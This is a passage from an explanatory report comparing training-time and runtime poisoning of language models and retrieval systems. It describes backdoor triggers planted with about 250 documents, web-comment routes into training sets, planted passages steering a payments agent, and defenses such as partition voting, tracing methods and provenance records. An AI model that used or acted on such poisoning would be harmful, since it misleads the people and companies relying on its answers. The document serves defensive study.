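The filter failed to keep the amendment out, which is the only reason it seemed to have no downside. It removed the amendment's passages, but the graph's descriptions of entities and relations, which don't record their sources, still contained text from it. The amendment's wording was distinctive enough to trace for 16 questions. It reached the model through the descriptions for 14 of them, and through a passage for none.

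The poison used the same route in the two cases described earlier, in which He inspected what the model had read. With the retrieval layer in place, alone or with the graph layer, nine answers still counted as successful attacks, and none of them cited a planted passage. The generation layer gave some protection by withholding answers, but no layer checked the descriptions. Labelling the source texts for credibility also leaves the descriptions unchecked.

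He recommends checking documents against the approved list before the system builds the graph, and recording sources for the descriptions as well. This would stop unapproved documents from entering through the graph, but it would also close the route that accidentally let the genuine amendment through. Until someone approved such an amendment, the system would probably answer 3 of the 20 questions correctly, as it did without the amendment. Similarly, if Quillon really passed a new review, the payments agent would keep refusing to pay until someone approved the new record.

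## Training-time poisoning and its defenses compared with runtime ones

A company can control who writes to its own documents, but it rarely controls its language model's training data. Developers train these models largely on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. If a falsehood gets into the model this way, a list of approved documents won't remove it.

### How many documents it takes

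Earlier studies assumed that a training-time attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half the models, including all of the largest, got about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that rate, the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

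The attack planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 of these documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

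Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they also learn more from each example, which may be why the extra text didn't protect them. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to a task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

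These are simple backdoors, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. They also put the poison directly into the training data, which an outsider can't do.

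### From a web comment to a training set

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in a training set. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and replaced existing comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. Each rate in the table covers only the pages that passed the previous stage.

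| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Removing duplicate documents did not affect whether the comments survived, presumably because each was on a different page. The overall rate, 0.13% of Common Crawl, is larger than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents).

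At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would have to post on only about 6,300. The true number could be higher, because some sites block automated posting in ways the archived pages don't show.

It doesn't follow that 6,300 comments can poison a large model, because the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, far longer than a comment, and many developers would filter out the gibberish in them. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

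False claims, however, seem to need a much larger dose. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The lowest dose was 0.001% of training tokens, which for the largest model is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length they tested. At that dose, this model preferred the favored company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both were fine-tuned as assistants, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%, a gap small enough to be chance. A dose 100 times larger left a gap of only 2.6 points after fine-tuning.

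### Defenses before, during and after training

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three points at which developers can act. Before training, they can look for suspicious examples and remove them. During training, they can favor examples that seem reliable or limit the influence of the rest. After training, they can test the model for backdoors, watch for inputs that contain a trigger, or try to train the bad behavior away. Methods used after training usually require the model's weights and a small set of clean data.

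The filters in the table above detect badly written pages, so a fluent but false comment on a well-written page has a fair chance of getting through. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of the page, trusting pages less if they accept anonymous posts, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what visitors have added.

Testing a finished model is difficult because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, and the developer doesn't know the trigger. Further training may weaken the poison without removing it. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), one of the main measures of an attack is persistence, meaning how well it survives later training and defenses.

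If the developer knows which examples are poisoned, retraining without them removes their effect on the model, but it can mean repeating the most expensive step in building it. Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the weights until the model behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples. The developer still has to identify them first, and it is hard to confirm that a backdoor is gone without knowing its trigger.

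### Voting over separately trained models

The isolate-and-vote defense also works on training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use a hash function to divide the training examples into groups, train a separate model on each group and let the models vote. Adding or deleting one example changes one group and therefore at most one vote, so the voting formula for groups of edges applies too. This holds only if training is exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds.

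The method was tested on images. The last column of the table shows the largest number of added or deleted training images at which certified accuracy was still 50%.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
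| 50,000 animals and vehicles | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 animals and vehicles | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With more models, the attacker has to overturn more votes, but each model learns from fewer images. This trade-off was worthwhile for digits, but on the other two datasets, using more models lowered both the accuracy and the certificate.

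Training many models can take less time than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used narrower networks as the groups of training data got smaller. Training 16 of these models on 1.28 million images took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-size model. But classifying 50,000 test images took 119 seconds with the 16 models, compared with 15 seconds with the full-size model.

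The method would be much harder to use for a large language model. Certifying an answer against 250 planted documents takes at least 501 models. If a developer split the 260 billion training tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model among them, each would get about 519 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 26 million parameters, so the 501 models would be of little use to a company that needs the original one.

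### Why ten passages tolerate so few poisons

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on what any defense can achieve. Suppose the most efficient learner needs at least n clean examples to make a particular prediction accurately, and the training set has N examples. Then

tolerable poisons ≤ a constant × N / n

The reasoning is that if N/n of the N examples are bad, a random sample of n will contain one bad example on average. The researchers prove the limit for several simplified problems, but it remains a conjecture in general.

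For handwritten digits, a model trained on about 50 images is right 77% of the time, and 60,000 images are enough to train 1,200 such models, each with a vote. A system that retrieves ten passages has at most ten votes, even if each passage can answer the question alone. If all ten agree, the result stays the same after four votes are changed. If the answer requires two passages, there are only five groups to vote, and a unanimous result withstands two changed votes. RobustRAG's certificate for free-text answers covers less, allowing for one bad passage in ten.

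The vote over passages tolerates a larger share of poisoned data, 40% compared with 0.7% for the digit images. But the attacker's effort depends on the number of items, and five passages are much easier to plant than several hundred images. A bigger document collection doesn't help, because the retriever still passes on only ten passages.

The payment question resembles one of the problems for which Wang, Levine and Feizi prove their limit. In that problem, the answers to different questions are unrelated, so a model can only memorize them, and the number of poisoned examples it can tolerate is proportional to the average number of examples per question. Records about other vendors likewise give no information about Quillon Freight, so tolerance to poisoning depends on how many independent records of Quillon's failed review the company has. If it has only one, a single planted record is enough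 to tie the vote.

The conjecture that larger training sets tolerate more poison is consistent with the finding that 250 documents can poison a model of any tested size. The conjecture describes the best possible defense, and ordinary training isn't a defense, because it produces a single model that learns from all the documents, including the 250.

Learning algorithms that need fewer examples raise the limit. Wang and colleagues trained on altered copies of the images as well as the originals, which doubled the vote's certified robustness for images of animals and vehicles and tripled it for traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

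### The defenses side by side

| | Training-time poisoning | Runtime poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender can inspect | The developer can search the training data and test the weights. A customer usually can't do either. | The company can read its own entries and log which ones the model used. |
| When the poison takes effect | After the developer trains and releases a model | Once the system can retrieve the entry |
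| Whom it affects | Potentially everyone who uses the model | Everyone whose agent reads that store |
| Budget in published attacks | About 250 documents for a simple backdoor | Often one to five passages per question |
| What a certificate costs | One trained model per group, and a call to each for every answer | One model call per group for every answer, with no training |
| How the defender finds the poison | Filtering the data, testing for backdoors or tracing examples through the model | Tracing a wrong answer to the entries behind it |
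| How the defender removes it | Retraining, unlearning or further clean training | Deleting the entry and everything derived from it |

Attackers can also delete data in both settings. Fendley and colleagues note that research on poisoning language models has almost entirely ignored deletion, while some studies of knowledge graphs have measured the damage.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

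A wrong answer from a document system leaves a much shorter list of suspects than one from a trained model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this in a method called RAGForensics:

1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer.
2. The system retrieves the top five passages for that question, and a language model judges whether each one pushes toward the reported answer.
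3. The system removes the passages that do and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found five passages that pass.

In tests against PoisonedRAG and a prompt injection attack, this approach missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. It worked about as well with 40 planted passages per question as with five. Zhang and colleagues also adapted a method for tracing poison in training data, which sorts examples into clusters and looks for the poisoned cluster. That method missed 30% to 63% of the PoisonedRAG passages.

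They then tested RAGForensics against attackers who knew how it works. Some inserted the correct answer into the planted text, and others added a sentence stating that the text supported it. RAGForensics still missed no more than 4.7% of the planted passages.

The method can also help distinguish training-time poisoning from runtime poisoning. If the system gives the same wrong answer after the flagged passages are removed, the fault probably lies in the model, which may simply lack the right information or may have been trained on bad data.

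RAGForensics depends heavily on the user's report, because it tells the judging model to ignore whether a passage is true. If someone at Quillon persuaded an employee to report "not approved" as a wrong answer, the method would flag the genuine record of the failed review for removal. A person should check the flagged passages before anyone deletes them. The method also can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors, since there is no particular answer to look for.

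*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which needs no report. Before the model answers, TRACE uses gradients to find the words in each passage that most increase the chance of the model starting with "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words appear in several of the five passages, and a second check confirms the result, TRACE raises an alarm. The words often include the answer the attacker wants the model to give.

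With Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with about nine for RAGForensics. At a balanced setting, it detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. TRACE can't distinguish agreement among genuine passages from agreement among planted ones, and it isn't designed to catch a single planted passage. It also requires access to the model's weights, which many companies don't have.

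### When deletion is enough

In a plain document collection, deleting every planted passage cures the system, as long as it hasn't saved anything based on them. (Deletion doesn't bring back a payment that the agent has already made.)

Derived text is harder to remove because later copies in an agent's memory, LightRAG's merged descriptions and GraphRAG's community summaries can all remain after the source is deleted. RAGForensics checks texts retrieved from a collection, but removing one of them doesn't correct a description that the RAG system wrote from it.

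If the company has recorded the sources of every summary, memory and description, it can then use those records to find and delete whatever came from the bad entry. If not, it can throw away the derived text and rebuild it from clean sources. Rebuilding is the runtime counterpart of retraining, but it should take far less computation because it doesn't change the language model.

A knowledge graph is easier to rebuild than an agent's memory because the documents behind the graph normally still exist. An agent's notes may be the only record of a past session, so a company that hasn't kept logs may have to choose between losing good memories and keeping bad ones.

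### Is runtime poisoning easier to carry out and to undo?

Runtime poisoning is easier for an attacker who wants one particular answer and can write to the store. One passage may be enough, it works quickly, and the attacker can often see the result and try again. If the payments agent looks up each vendor's status in the company's records, someone at Quillon would gain nothing by posting thousands of web comments for a future model to learn from. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, an article on clinical use, similarly judges that for deployed retrieval and agent tools, instructions hidden in retrieved content are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

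But a training-time attacker can have easier access. They can post on public websites without touching the victim's systems, while an outsider may be unable to reach a well-guarded company store. Most runtime attackers also have to prepare text for each question or topic. A backdoor can affect every customer of a model at once, while runtime poison affects only the agents that read it.

Runtime poison is easier to undo once someone has found it, provided that little or nothing has been derived from it. The company running the agent can also remove it without outside help, whereas a customer with a poisoned model has to wait for the developer or switch to another model. However, an attacker can plant a new passage the day after the company deletes the old one, but can't add to a training set once training ends. Training-time poison may also fade as developers continue training on clean data,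 while a planted passage stays as the attacker wrote it until someone removes it or better passages push it out of the search results.

### Where the two meet

A false comment on a public page can serve as both runtime and training-time poisoning. An agent that searches the web may read it today, and a crawler may copy it into the training set of a future model. Runtime poisoning requires one page that ranks well for the question, while training-time poisoning probably requires thousands of pages. If the website deletes the comment, agents that open the page will no longer see it, but copies in old crawls remain.

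Websites can therefore help prevent both kinds of poisoning by requiring an account to post, limiting how fast anyone can post, or moderating comments. Graf and colleagues found that 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so better default settings in WordPress could make a large difference.

A company can also carry poison from a store into a model by fine-tuning it on an agent's past work. Suppose a planted passage leads the payments agent to approve Quillon, and the company later fine-tunes the model on its record of completed payments. The mistaken approval is now a training example, and deleting the passage won't remove what the model learned. Adding more clean examples may not help much, judging by Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, though those used triggers and harmful requests instead of false facts. A log of which entries the agent read in each session would let the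 company exclude sessions that relied on a poisoned entry from the training data.

Training-time poisoning can also corrupt what an agent consults at runtime. The language model that writes the agent's memories or extracts its knowledge graph could have a backdoor that makes it produce false entries. These would look like the system's normal output, and there might be no planted document to trace them to.

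### Checking a poisoned medical model against a knowledge graph

Alber, Yang and colleagues used a knowledge graph to defend against training-time poisoning. They simulated an attack that planted false medical information in a popular training set, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary of their study by the US government's AHRQ PSNet. NYU Langone, the New York medical center, identifies the training set as the Pile and reports that standard benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models.

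*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful responses rose by 4.8% when false information made up 0.001% of the training data. The researchers screened the model's responses against biomedical knowledge graphs, which caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. The screen's F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about a fifth of the responses it flagged were harmless.

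This kind of screen doesn't have to find the poisoned documents or repair the model, so a hospital could use it on a model whose training data it has never seen. But the defense then depends on the graph, which is itself a runtime store. An attacker could get a false claim about a drug past the screen by adding a matching triple to the graph, or make the screen flag correct advice by deleting a true triple. In the ROAR experiments, a small number of planted facts changed many answers from a medical graph.

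The hospital would therefore have to record where each fact came from and control who can edit the graph. It should also avoid a graph that a language model extracted from web pages that are also in the training data. A false claim on those pages could end up in both the graph and the training data, and the screen would then confirm the model's mistake.
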